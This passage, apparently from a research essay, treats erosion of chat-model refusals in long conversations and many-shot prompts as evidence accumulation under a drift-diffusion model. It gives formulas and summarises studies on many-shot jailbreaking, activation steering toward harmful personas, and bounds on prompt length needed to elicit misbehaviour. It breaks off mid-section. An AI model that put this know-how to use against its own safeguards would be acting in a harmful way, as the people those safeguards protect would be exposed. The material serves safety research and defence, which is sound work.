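# Long conversations as sequential evidence accumulation toward unsafe behavior

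## Refusal in long conversations and the diffusion model of decisions

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. Developers also train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or self-harm. A chat model that refuses a request in the first message sometimes grants it after twenty more messages, or after a long series of written examples in which similar requests succeed.

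In the diffusion model of decisions, a psychological theory of how people make quick choices, noisy evidence adds up over time until the total reaches a threshold, and the person then responds. (Diffusion language models and image generators share the name but are unrelated.) If refusal gives way in a similar manner, researchers could separately measure how much each message adds, where the total stood before the conversation began, how much of the earlier conversation still counts, and how high the threshold is. Defenses would differ in which of these they change.

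No published study appears to have fitted a full diffusion model to a language model's safety decisions. The closest work is perhaps *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), which treats refusal as a process that changes over a long interaction and describes it with variables such as "pressure" and "competence". These variables are used to interpret conversation logs, and the paper explicitly does not claim that they are linked to states inside the model. The diffusion model is therefore an analogy here, though it has exact formulas that data could contradict.

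### What a chat model reads at each turn

A chat model keeps no running memory of a conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the surrounding software assembles a single document containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), all earlier messages and replies, and the new message at the end. The model processes this document and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Providers store intermediate results to save computation, but processing the same text from scratch would produce the same results. The document grows with each exchange, up to a maximum length called the context window. When a conversation exceeds that length, the software has to drop or summarize the older parts.

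The model's parameters are the same at turn 30 as at turn 1, so any change in its behavior comes from the text of the conversation. That text includes the model's own replies, so a refusal or concession at turn 3 is part of what the model processes at turn 4. A later message can also change the meaning of an earlier one, which could not happen if the model kept only a running total of evidence and discarded the messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect a request with earlier signs of distress, which may change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary alone. The same announcement introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another for a limited time.

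### Refusal, many-shot prompts and multi-turn manipulation

In the simplest refusal, the model declines and says nothing more, but many current refusals include some help. OpenAI trains its models toward what it calls safe completions, replies that are as helpful as safety limits allow. For example, a model may give a partial or high-level answer in place of dangerous detail. A reply may also steer the user toward help or a safer alternative. To calculate a failure rate, researchers have to decide which replies count as failures, and their cutoff need not match any point at which the model's behavior changes.

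Many-shot prompts and multi-turn manipulation are two common ways to put a lot of text in front of a model before the request that matters. A many-shot prompt is a single prompt containing dozens or hundreds of example exchanges, which the model tends to imitate. One person writes all of it, including the replies in the examples, and the model answers once. Experimenters can set the number of examples exactly, which is why this setting has yielded a learning curve. Multi-turn manipulation spreads an attempt to obtain unsafe behavior over several exchanges. The model answers at every step, its answers become part of the history, and the user reads each one before writing the next message. The text at turn 12 therefore depends on what the model did at turn 11, whereas the examples in a many-shot prompt are fixed before the model answers, even if the two texts are about the same length.

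Long conversations can also go wrong in ordinary use, without manipulation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August after cases in which people in acute crisis had been using ChatGPT, states that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT may respond to a first mention of suicidal intent by giving a hotline number, as it should, yet much later in the same exchange give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI is describing its own product and has access to far more conversations than any outside researcher, but the statement includes no rates or turn counts.

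OpenAI has since reported over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5, even in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others, on internal tests where the risk becomes clear only over time. Developers thus now train for long conversations and test them separately. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on a model's tests), Anthropic gives single-turn and multi-turn results side by side and reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved both.

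### How much the number of turns matters

*TAF-MED* (August 2026), a medical study, covers 4,000 three-turn conversations with several models in which the user declares an intention to treat themselves. An automated judge graded all 12,000 replies and rated 26.4% unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. In 71.6% of conversations, at least one reply was unsafe. Of the 2,915 conversations whose first reply was strictly safe, 1,789 (61.4%) later produced an unsafe one. That share ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for the worst model. The worst model gave fewer unsafe replies than GPT-5.4 Mini at the first turn (25.8% against 33.8%), but far more of its conversations that started safely later became unsafe (96.2% against 70.9%).

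The any-turn figure can rise even if no evidence accumulates, because more turns give the model more chances to fail. A model with a fixed 5% probability of an unsafe reply at every turn would fail at least once in 64% of twenty-turn conversations. *TAF-MED* shows more than this, because the rate per turn also rose after the first turn. But the follow-up message differs from the opening message in content as well as position, and a user who asks for more specific guidance at turn 2 might have received it by asking at turn 1. Attributing the rise to accumulation would require sending the same final message after histories of different lengths.

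Two other comparisons use broader material. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored models on isolated requests and on continuing conversations. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (rank correlation 0.73), but there were exceptions. GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single requests and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite went from third to eighth. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), users clarify over several turns that their intentions are harmless. Conversations that began with a hard refusal ended about as harmful as those that began with compliance, so the strength of the first refusal is a poor guide to the safety of the whole conversation. Yet in a regression on the same conversations, safety at the first turn did predict overall safety (coefficient 0.56), and each additional clarifying message was associated with a modest decrease in safety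 (0.35). The regression resembles a diffusion model in having a starting level and a change per message, but it has no threshold and doesn't account for when a failure occurs.

By contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent difference between eight models' single-turn refusal rates and their rates on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model carries out harmful tasks with software tools over many steps. The rates differed by 0.063 on average, with four models refusing more in the multi-turn version and four refusing less. The paper presents this as a check on single-turn testing, not as a controlled comparison. The agent also receives the whole request at the start, and later turns bring tool results rather than a user's pressure, reassurance or reframing. If accumulation is real, it depends on what the turns contain, and the number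 of turns alone may have little effect.

### From Wald's test to the diffusion model

The mathematics began in inspection and testing. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed a way to decide between two hypotheses while the data were still arriving, which Wald published as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the tester divides its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. The product of these ratios measures the weight of all the data so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each observation raises or lowers a running total, and the tester stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit.

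Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. A head is 1.5 times as probable under the first hypothesis, so each head adds log 1.5, about 0.41, to the running total, and each tail subtracts the same amount. To hold errors to about 5% either way, the tester sets the limits at plus and minus log 19, about 2.94, and stops once heads or tails leads by eight. The number of tosses is not fixed beforehand, so the test ends sooner when the results clearly favor one side. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

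The running sum is a random walk. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) shows how the walk becomes a diffusion process as the samples become more frequent and the jumps shrink. The sum is then a continuous quantity that moves at a steady average rate with random disturbance added. Psychologists had by then used both random walks and diffusion processes for decades to explain how fast and how accurately people choose between two responses.

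The version of the diffusion model most used today goes back to Ratcliff's *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978). In the task it modeled, people judged whether a test word had appeared on a list they had studied. Ratcliff described comparing the word with an item in memory as counting matching and nonmatching features. The counter starts at Z, goes up by one for each match and goes down by one for each mismatch. The comparison ends as a match if the counter reaches A and as a nonmatch if it reaches zero. In the continuous form, the counter's average speed, called the drift rate, equals the similarity between the word and the memory. The counter climbs quickly for a close match, but for a doubtful one it wanders, takes longer to reach a boundary and sometimes reaches the wrong one.

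Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, reviewed the theory after thirty years of use and tested it on a task in which people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. Their account has five main components:

- The drift rate v is the average change in evidence per unit of time, and reflects the quality of the information in the stimulus.
- The noise s is the random variation around that average within a single decision. Because of it, decisions with the same drift rate end at different times and sometimes at different boundaries.
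- The starting point is the level of evidence before the stimulus arrives.
- The threshold, or bound, is the level at which the person responds. A two-choice task has one for each response.
- Non-decision time is what remains of the response time, mainly taking in the stimulus and carrying out the movement.

The model is appealing because these components behave so separately. When Ratcliff and McKoon made the dots harder to judge, a change in drift rate alone accounted for the results, and when they told people to hurry, a change in the thresholds did. The two changes also affect the spread of response times differently. A lower drift rate delays the slowest responses about four times as much as the fastest, whereas a change in the distance between thresholds shifts the slowest about twice as much as the fastest. Psychologists use the term "selective influence" for the general requirement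 that a manipulation meant for one parameter should change only that parameter.

### Turns and examples as time steps

When the model is applied to conversations, turns or the examples in a many-shot prompt replace seconds, and safe and unsafe behavior replace the person's two responses. The natural measure of accumulated evidence is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of unsafe behavior to the probability of safe behavior. At log-odds of zero the two are equally probable, and at −3 unsafe behavior has a probability of about 5%.

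| Component | In a human experiment | Proposed counterpart in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | A fraction of a second | One turn, or one example in a many-shot prompt |
| Drift rate | Quality of the information in the stimulus | Average shift in log-odds per turn or example |
| Noise | Random variation within one decision | Variation in that shift from one turn or example to the next |
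| Starting point | Bias before the stimulus appears | Log-odds before the conversation begins, as training and system prompt have left them |
| Threshold | Evidence required for a response | Level at which behavior becomes unsafe |
| Non-decision time | Taking in the stimulus, moving the hand | Turns that have no bearing on the request |

In Wald's test, evidence is a reason to believe one hypothesis over another. In this account of conversations, it is anything that raises the odds of the model behaving unsafely, whether or not it is a good reason to do so, so flattery or repetition would count if they had that effect. Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average for its error rates does not apply to conversations, since nobody supposes that a model drawn slowly into unsafe behavior is running an efficient test.

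A more serious obstacle is that Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to fast two-choice decisions made in a single stage, with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, likewise describe evidence arriving at a constant rate during the second or two that a decision takes. Whether the model fits slower choices is doubtful even for people. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, thought that these probably involve several attempts at a decision. A thirty-turn conversation contains thirty separate replies, so it is far from a single-stage decision. The formulas apply mathematically to any quantity that adds up noisily, whatever the time scale, but the experiments that led psychologists to trust the parameters do not carry over to conversations.

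The increments may also violate the formulas' assumptions. Wald's test and the basic diffusion model both treat successive pieces of evidence as independent and the drift rate as constant. But a user's messages are not independent if the user reads each reply before writing the next one, and the drift rate changes if the user escalates. Replacing a changing drift rate with its average does not reliably solve the problem. In *Time-averaged drift approximations are inconsistent for inference in drift diffusion models*, Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2026) analyze a case with one threshold, where the drift rate is constant until a known time and zero afterwards. The averaging method overestimates the true drift rate, and more data does not remove the error. A conversation in which the user pushes for five turns and then stops pushing for ten follows much the same pattern.

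In reasoning models, evidence might accumulate over thinking tokens, the text a model writes for its own use before each reply, as well as over the turns of a conversation. This may not happen in every model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in one distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's output), the first sentence of the reasoning largely determined whether the model would refuse.

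### One threshold: formulas and a worked example

Let x be the accumulated evidence, and let D be the distance from the starting point up to the threshold for unsafe behavior. Over a short interval dt the evidence changes by

dx = v dt + s dW,

where dW is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance dt. The first-passage time is the moment at which x first reaches the threshold. For a positive drift rate it follows the inverse Gaussian distribution, which has the density

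p(t) = D / (s√(2πt³)) · exp(−(D − vt)² / (2s²t)).

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, collect the consequences. In the present notation,

mean = D/v and variance = D·s²/v³.

The mean failure time is the distance to the boundary divided by the drift rate. The variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift rate, so slower accumulation makes failure times both later and much more variable.

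When the drift rate is negative, so that the average message moves the model away from unsafe behavior, noise can still carry the total up to the threshold. It may also never do so. Liu and colleagues include the formula in a theorem:

probability of ever crossing = exp(−2|v|D/s²).

At a drift rate of exactly zero the crossing is certain to happen eventually, but the mean waiting time is infinite.

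With s = 1, D = 4 and v = 0.5, the mean time to failure is 4/0.5 = 8 turns. The variance is 4/0.125 = 32, so the standard deviation is 5.7 turns. Two different defenses could each double the mean to 16 turns. Doubling the distance to 8 gives a standard deviation of 8 turns, while halving the drift rate to 0.25 gives one of 16. The table also shows the share of conversations that have failed by turn 3 and by turn 20, calculated from the same distribution.

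| Drift rate | Distance | Mean (turns) | Standard deviation | Crossed by turn 3 | Crossed by turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 | 12% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 0.015% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 5% | 75% |

The two defenses would seem nearly equal in a twenty-turn test. In a three-turn test, doubling the distance would appear to eliminate failures, while halving the drift rate would leave one conversation in twenty failing. So the number of turns in an evaluation can determine which defense seems better, and a mean alone is not enough to identify which parameter a defense has changed.

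With a drift rate of v = −0.1 and a distance of D = 4, the chance of ever crossing the threshold is exp(−0.8), or 45%. Doubling the distance to 8 lowers it to exp(−1.6), or 20%. A greater distance helps much more here than when the drift rate is positive, because it reduces the share of conversations that ever fail. With a positive drift rate, messages push toward failure on average, so a long enough conversation is certain to fail and a greater distance only delays the failure. The sign of the drift rate therefore matters more for safety than its size, and the sign probably depends on the user, since manipulative and ordinary users send different messages.

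These formulas are approximations for conversations because they assume that evidence moves continuously, while in a conversation it jumps once per turn. A path that would have touched the threshold mid-turn and come back is missed, and a path that does cross usually lands somewhat beyond the threshold. A standard correction for normally distributed steps adds about 0.58s to the distance to the threshold. In the first example, this raises the mean from 8 turns to about 9, and with v = −0.1 it lowers the chance of ever crossing from 45% to about 40%. The error is tolerable when failure takes ten turns or more. When most failures come at turn 2 or 3, the continuous formulas are unreliable, and it is better to calculate directly with discrete steps.

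### Replies at every turn, and a second threshold

In the usual human experiment, people respond when they are ready, but a chat model must reply to each message, whatever the evidence so far. Bogacz and colleagues distinguish free response from interrogation, in which the experimenter demands an answer at a set time and the answer depends on whether the total evidence is above or below a criterion at that time. If we treat a conversation as a series of interrogations, a reply is unsafe when the total is above the threshold at that turn, and a later reply can be safe again. With D = 4 and v = 0.5, half of all conversations are above the threshold at turn 8, while 63% have been above it at some point by then.

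The medical conversations in *TAF-MED* have this pattern, with 53.1% of replies unsafe at the last turn and 71.6% of conversations unsafe at least once. But a constant drift rate doesn't explain why the share of unsafe replies rose to 63.0% and then fell to 53.1%. If the process starts below the threshold, a positive drift rate produces more unsafe replies at every successive turn, and a negative one never puts more than half of the conversations above the threshold. The third message must have pushed the models differently from the second, or some models must have corrected themselves after seeing their own unsafe reply in the transcript. Recovery comes too late for someone who has already received dangerous medical guidance, which is the argument for treating the first unsafe reply as the event that counts.

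Some conversations may also end in the other direction, with the model settled into refusal or the user giving up. That calls for a second threshold, at a distance L below the starting point. Srivastava and colleagues give the choice probability for any starting point. Written with the two distances, it is

probability of reaching the unsafe threshold first = (1 − exp(−2vL/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2v(L + D)/s²)),

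which becomes L/(L + D) when the drift rate is zero. With v = −0.1, s = 1 and both distances equal to 4, the probability is 31%. With only the upper threshold it was 45%. The difference consists of conversations that would have wandered down a long way and then come back up to fail, had nothing ended them first.

### Why failure times cannot separate starting point from threshold

The one-threshold formulas depend on the starting point and the threshold only through the distance D between them. If a model starts at −2 and fails at 2, D is 4. Raising the threshold to 6 or lowering the starting point to −6 would each increase D to 8. Both changes give the same density of failure times, so the mean, the variance, the share of early failures and the chance of never failing are also the same. A researcher who records only the turn at which each conversation failed could not tell the two changes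 apart, however many conversations they collected.

These data cannot determine the noise either. Ratcliff and McKoon treat s as a scaling parameter. Doubling it along with the other quantities on the evidence scale leaves the predictions unchanged, so the worked example could set s = 1 without loss. Failure times can determine only two ratios, distance to noise and drift rate to noise, plus a delay if some opening turns do not count.

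This matters for defenses. Safety training that makes a model more reluctant before a conversation begins would lower the starting point, while training that leaves the initial inclination alone but makes the model withstand more pressure before giving way would raise the threshold. If log-odds govern the replies, the first kind should also lower the rate of unsafe first replies in single-turn tests. A study of failure times, however, would show the same increase in D for both.

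Human experiments avoid this problem because they have two thresholds and record which one the person reached. Moving the starting point toward one response moves it away from the other, so one set of responses speeds up while the other slows down. The same method would work for conversations if settled refusal were an observable outcome. With both distances at 4 and v = −0.1, the chance of reaching the unsafe threshold first is 31%. Raising the unsafe threshold by 2 reduces it to 19%. Lowering the starting point by 2 instead reduces it to 12%, because that change also brings settled refusal nearer. If there were only the unsafe threshold, either change would give the same 30% chance of ever reaching it.

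Few multi-turn tests record anything that would qualify as a lower threshold. A refusal at turn 5 does not, since the user may go on to turn 6. The alternative is to measure the evidence itself, for instance by estimating the model's log-odds of unsafe behavior before the first message and again just before the reply in which it fails. Fading memory would also help separate the starting point from the threshold. If earlier evidence gradually loses its influence, so does the starting point, while the threshold stays the same, and the two then affect the failure times differently.

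## Drift rate: how much each example or message adds

Drift rate is easiest to measure in many-shot prompts, because with many models experimenters can read the probability of the next reply directly instead of counting failures. Researchers therefore know much more about how much each example adds than about how much each message in a real conversation adds.

### The many-shot power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts with up to hundreds of examples on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all since superseded. On tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 consistently got it to comply. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples got all five models to adopt the trait.

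Between those extremes the change was regular. If P is the probability of the harmful response after n examples, then

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K.

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that adding examples doesn't lower. If K is zero and α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the negative log-probability. A response with a probability of 1% after 4 examples would reach 10% after 16, 32% after 64 and 56% after 256.

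Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on ordinary question-answering tasks unrelated to safety. They concluded that many-shot prompts probably work through in-context learning, a language model's general ability to pick up a task from examples without changes to its parameters. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they learned faster from the same examples. Relabeling the speakers in the examples and most of the fine-tuning they tried moved the whole curve up or down but left its slope about the same.

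Getting a drift rate from the exponent α requires converting negative log-probabilities to log-odds. This is simple for a one-word answer. When P is close to 1, −log P is close to 1 − P, so if K is zero, the log-odds are roughly α·log n − log C. Each doubling of the number of examples therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds, and the hundredth example adds far less than the second. For a written reply, P is the probability of one particular text. A model could become much more likely to comply in some form while that exact text stayed very improbable, so exponents measured on written replies are weak evidence about the odds of unsafe behavior.

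### From Bayes' rule to the belief model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, work in log-odds from the start. They treat the language model as if it weighed two possibilities, a target persona c and its complement c′, which covers every other way of behaving. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the persona after a context x:

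log-odds = log [p(c)/p(c′)] + log [p(x|c)/p(x|c′)].

The first term, b, is the log-odds before any examples. The second is the evidence in the context, the same log-likelihood ratio that Wald's test adds up.

They fill in the second term by assuming that a possibility loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every example answer that contradicts it. In their experiments, all the example answers fit the persona, so the persona loses nothing, the alternative loses the same amount each time, and the evidence for the persona is proportional to the number of examples, N. So far, the model has a constant drift rate.

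Real learning curves flatten too much for that. Bigelow and colleagues therefore borrow a power law and let the nth example contribute A·n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of N examples gives approximately

A·N^(1−α)/(1−α) = γN^(1−α),

where γ stands for A/(1−α). Bayes' rule does not imply this discount. It is an assumption taken from earlier measurements, and it is the reason the drift rate in this model shrinks as the prompt grows.

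The last term comes from activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. To find the direction, the experimenters subtract the average activations for one kind of answer from the average for the contrasting kind. Suppose that the log-odds of the persona depend linearly on how far the activations point that way. Adding the direction with strength m then raises the log-odds by a·m, whatever the text says. Steering acts like a change in the prior, and the whole model is

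log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The probability of the persona's answer is the sigmoid of this quantity, p = 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)), so positive log-odds favor the persona. (One equation in the paper has the opposite sign inside the sigmoid.) Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the persona becomes as likely as its alternative:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

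### Lowering the prior and weakening the examples

For a model without steering, with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of N, so the crossover comes at 6² = 36 examples. Lowering b by 2 moves the crossover to 8² = 64 examples. Halving γ instead moves it to 12² = 144. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer as N increases.

| Examples | b = −6, γ = 1 | b = −8, γ = 1 | b = −6, γ = 0.5 |
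|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| 16 | 12% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 50% | 12% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 98% | 50% |

A test without examples would show an improvement only from lowering the prior. At 16 examples, lowering the prior and weakening the effect of each example are equally good defenses. Beyond that, weakening each example's effect is better, and its advantage grows as examples are added.

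The effect of lowering the prior depends heavily on α. If each example adds the same amount of evidence (α = 0), moving b from −6 to −8 would raise the crossover from 6 examples to 8. With α = 0.75, the same change would raise it from 1,296 to 4,096. Making a model more reluctant at the outset therefore protects it much more when later examples add little evidence.

### How well the belief model fits

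Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two versions of moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a statement was something the model would say. "Yes" matched the persona for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so a model that learned only to say yes would not have scored well. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength over 33 values, drew 100 random sequences of examples for each combination, and measured the probabilities of the two answers.

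Most of the work used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The parameters a, b, γ and α were estimated from some of the steering strengths and then used to predict the curves for the others. Predictions and measurements correlated at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and at 0.97 for the crossover points. For two other small models, the same correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 0.97 on both measures (Gemma-2-9B). Predictions for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B also correlated at 0.98, although it needed only a few examples to take on a persona.

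A correlation is a lenient measure here, since any two curves that climb from near 0 to near 1 over the same range will correlate strongly. The held-out data also came from the same personas and the same range of prompt lengths. The test best supports the claim that steering and examples add together in log-odds. It is weaker evidence that a fit on short prompts would forecast long ones, where the competing formulas disagree. In the worked example, going from 144 examples to 576 would cut the remaining probability of the alternative answer from 0.25% to about two in a hundred million. Under the power law with the same exponent and no floor, the same increase would only halve that probability.

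The linear account of steering also has limits. At high steering strengths, answers moved toward chance (50%) even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. At moderate strengths, though, the linear account's predictions are more exact than those of most accounts of unsafe behavior.

### What the belief model lacks as a diffusion model

The formula has a starting point, b, and an average change per example, but no noise. It predicts one probability for given values of N and m, and doesn't describe how two prompts with the same number of examples might differ. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages and note that it fits these better than it fits the raw data. A smooth average could hide differences between individual prompts, such as abrupt switches at different lengths.

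The formula also has no first-passage rule. Reaching the crossover N* does not end the process, and the model can still give the safe answer at N* + 1, so the formula does not predict a distribution of failure times.

Adding noise to the model would show how much the shrinking drift rate matters. In the worked example, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the thirty-sixth adds 0.08. A prompt that is ahead of the average by 1 therefore crosses the threshold at 25 examples instead of 36, and one that is behind by 1 crosses at 49. Independent noise in each example would also accumulate in proportion to the square root of N, as fast as the evidence does when α is 0.5. The evidence would then never outgrow the noise, as it eventually does with a constant drift rate. Failures would be spread over a very wide range of lengths, and the formulas for a constant drift rate would describe them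 badly.

### Does each further example really add less?

Later examples probably do add less evidence than earlier ones, but a good fit is not enough to establish this. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Bayes' rule but keeps the evidence per example constant, and its curves still flatten. They flatten because the predicted probability of the next reply is a weighted average of its probabilities under different tasks, and once one task has nearly all the weight, more examples make little difference.

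Arora and colleagues compared this law with two power laws and a logistic curve on seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 and 0.164 for the power laws, and 0.160 for the logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian law was best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%. Because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well, they explicitly do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The same caution applies to the drift rate, because the curves can look similar whether each example adds a constant or a shrinking amount of evidence.

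Newer data suggest that later examples add less than the first few. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 up to 12 harmful examples in text, images or both. With text examples, GPT-5.4's rate of harmful replies rose from 10.8% with none to 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve. Converted to log-odds, the first four examples added 1.22, the next four 0.30 and the last four 0.46. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, the three increases were 1.03, 0.38 and 0.35. The conversion is rough because the rates have errors of about two percentage points and pool many different requests, but the first four examples clearly accounted for most of the increase in both models.

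One reason may be repetition, since an example seems to count for less when it resembles earlier ones. GPT-5.4 failed 26.2% of the time when all the text examples came from a single category of harm, and 41.9% of the time when they covered eight. The framework of Zhang and colleagues adds each example's contribution to a prior, as the belief model does, but subtracts an amount for each pair of similar examples. This correction cannot hold for long prompts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, and the total would eventually fall if the amount subtracted per pair stayed the same.

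The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much harmless examples reduce harmful replies. With the text examples spread over the turns of a conversation, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful replies 38.2% of the time after four harmful examples. Adding four harmless ones reduced the rate to 33.6%. With two harmful examples the rate was 28.8%, and adding six harmless ones reduced it to 24.6%. Each harmless example lowered the log-odds of a harmful reply by about 0.04 or 0.05, while each harmful example after the first raised them by about 0.15 on average. At these rates, it would take three or four harmless examples to cancel one harmful example.

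Spreading the examples over turns made only a modest difference. Eight harmful text examples gave a failure rate of 47.1% across turns and 53.1% in a single prompt. This is some reason to think results from many-shot prompts carry over to conversations. But the experimenters chose the content of the turns beforehand, and a message written to exploit the model's last reply could raise the failure rate far more than an average example does.

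### How much text is enough

An earlier theorem reaches a similar structure from weaker ingredients. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, where the ill-behaved component has a small weight w. They imagine a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good, and assume that the ill-behaved component averages some negative score or worse after any prompt. The theorem states that a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average to within ε of that negative score, or below it, and that a sufficient length in sentences is

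(1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

β is a minimum drift rate. In text typical of the ill-behaved component, each further sentence must raise the log-likelihood ratio of that component to the other by more than β on average. Since w is small, log(1/w) is roughly the distance from the starting log-odds to even odds. The main term is therefore distance divided by drift rate, the same expression as the mean failure time in a diffusion model with one threshold. The other two terms account for moving from even odds to near certainty.

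Because the bound grows only logarithmically as the ill-behaved component becomes rarer, developers gain little by making it rarer. Making it a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated from Llama 2 models that log(1/w) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. For ε = 0.1, those ranges give bounds of about one to seven sentences. They could not extract the two components from a real model and used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. In one of their tests, though, a Llama 2 chat model lost its good behavior after about three sentences, as the estimates implied.

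The theorem applies only if w stays above zero after training and the sentences keep supplying evidence. Wolf and colleagues note that β may decay as a power law with the length of the prompt, which is close to the discount in the belief model. The necessary length would then grow faster than the logarithm of 1/w. If the evidence faded so quickly that its total stayed below the distance to be covered, no length would be guaranteed to work. The theorem also shows only that such a prompt exists, not that an ordinary long conversation will contain one.

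The paper also proves a second version of the result for conversations. Early replies most likely come from the well-behaved component, and each one then counts as evidence for that component on later turns. In the bound, the user needs about two or three sentences to offset each sentence of the model's replies, based on the paper's estimates for Llama 2. A refusal early in a conversation therefore contributes a negative step, provided that the model's later behavior follows its earlier text.

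Unlike the belief model, the theory also includes noise. Wolf and colleagues limit how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence. For one behavior, they estimated a variance of about 50 per sentence, or a standard deviation of 7, compared with a minimum average of about 20. Noise of that size would matter little after a few sentences. But they measured it on text sampled from a model trained to show the behavior, where nearly every sentence adds evidence in the same direction, and a human user's messages would be far less uniform.

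### What the evidence is evidence for

The two hypotheses in Wald's test are known before the first observation. Nobody knows what they are in a language model, and each of these frameworks defines them differently. Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence about a persona. Arora and colleagues refer instead to a task, Zhang and colleagues to a safe or a harmful mode, and Wolf and colleagues to components that might reflect different sources of training text.

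The fits provide little evidence for choosing among these accounts, because any account in which examples make one pattern more likely than another would predict curves like these. Bigelow and colleagues still obtained a correlation of 0.96 when they applied their formula to a task with no persona, in which the examples mislabeled sentences about financial news. The power law also holds for ordinary question answering.

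When Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content, examples from the discrimination category alone failed to elicit it. A mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. The mix may suggest an assistant that answers everything, whereas examples from one category may suggest an assistant that makes only one kind of exception. If so, the amount of evidence an example adds can depend on the other examples in the prompt, and a single drift rate per example would be too simple.

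The user's intent is a third candidate, and perhaps the most important in real conversations. A message in which someone explains that they work in a hospital is evidence about who is asking and why, much more than about the assistant's persona, and it might properly change the answer. Intent can also reverse the sign of a step, as when earlier signs of distress make an ordinary-looking question a reason for caution. The many-shot experiments leave out intent, because their examples show what an assistant did and not what a particular person wants. Their drift rates may not apply to users who argue, explain themselves or reveal distress.

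### Harmless and meaningless text

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that text can have an effect even when it bears on neither of two competing hypotheses, which should not happen if examples work by supporting one over the other. They selected 50 clearly harmful requests that models refused when asked alone, and placed up to 128,000 tokens of other text in front of them. This text was harmful questions with answers, harmless questions with answers, one exchange repeated many times, ordinary prose, or meaningless placeholder text. The models were from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

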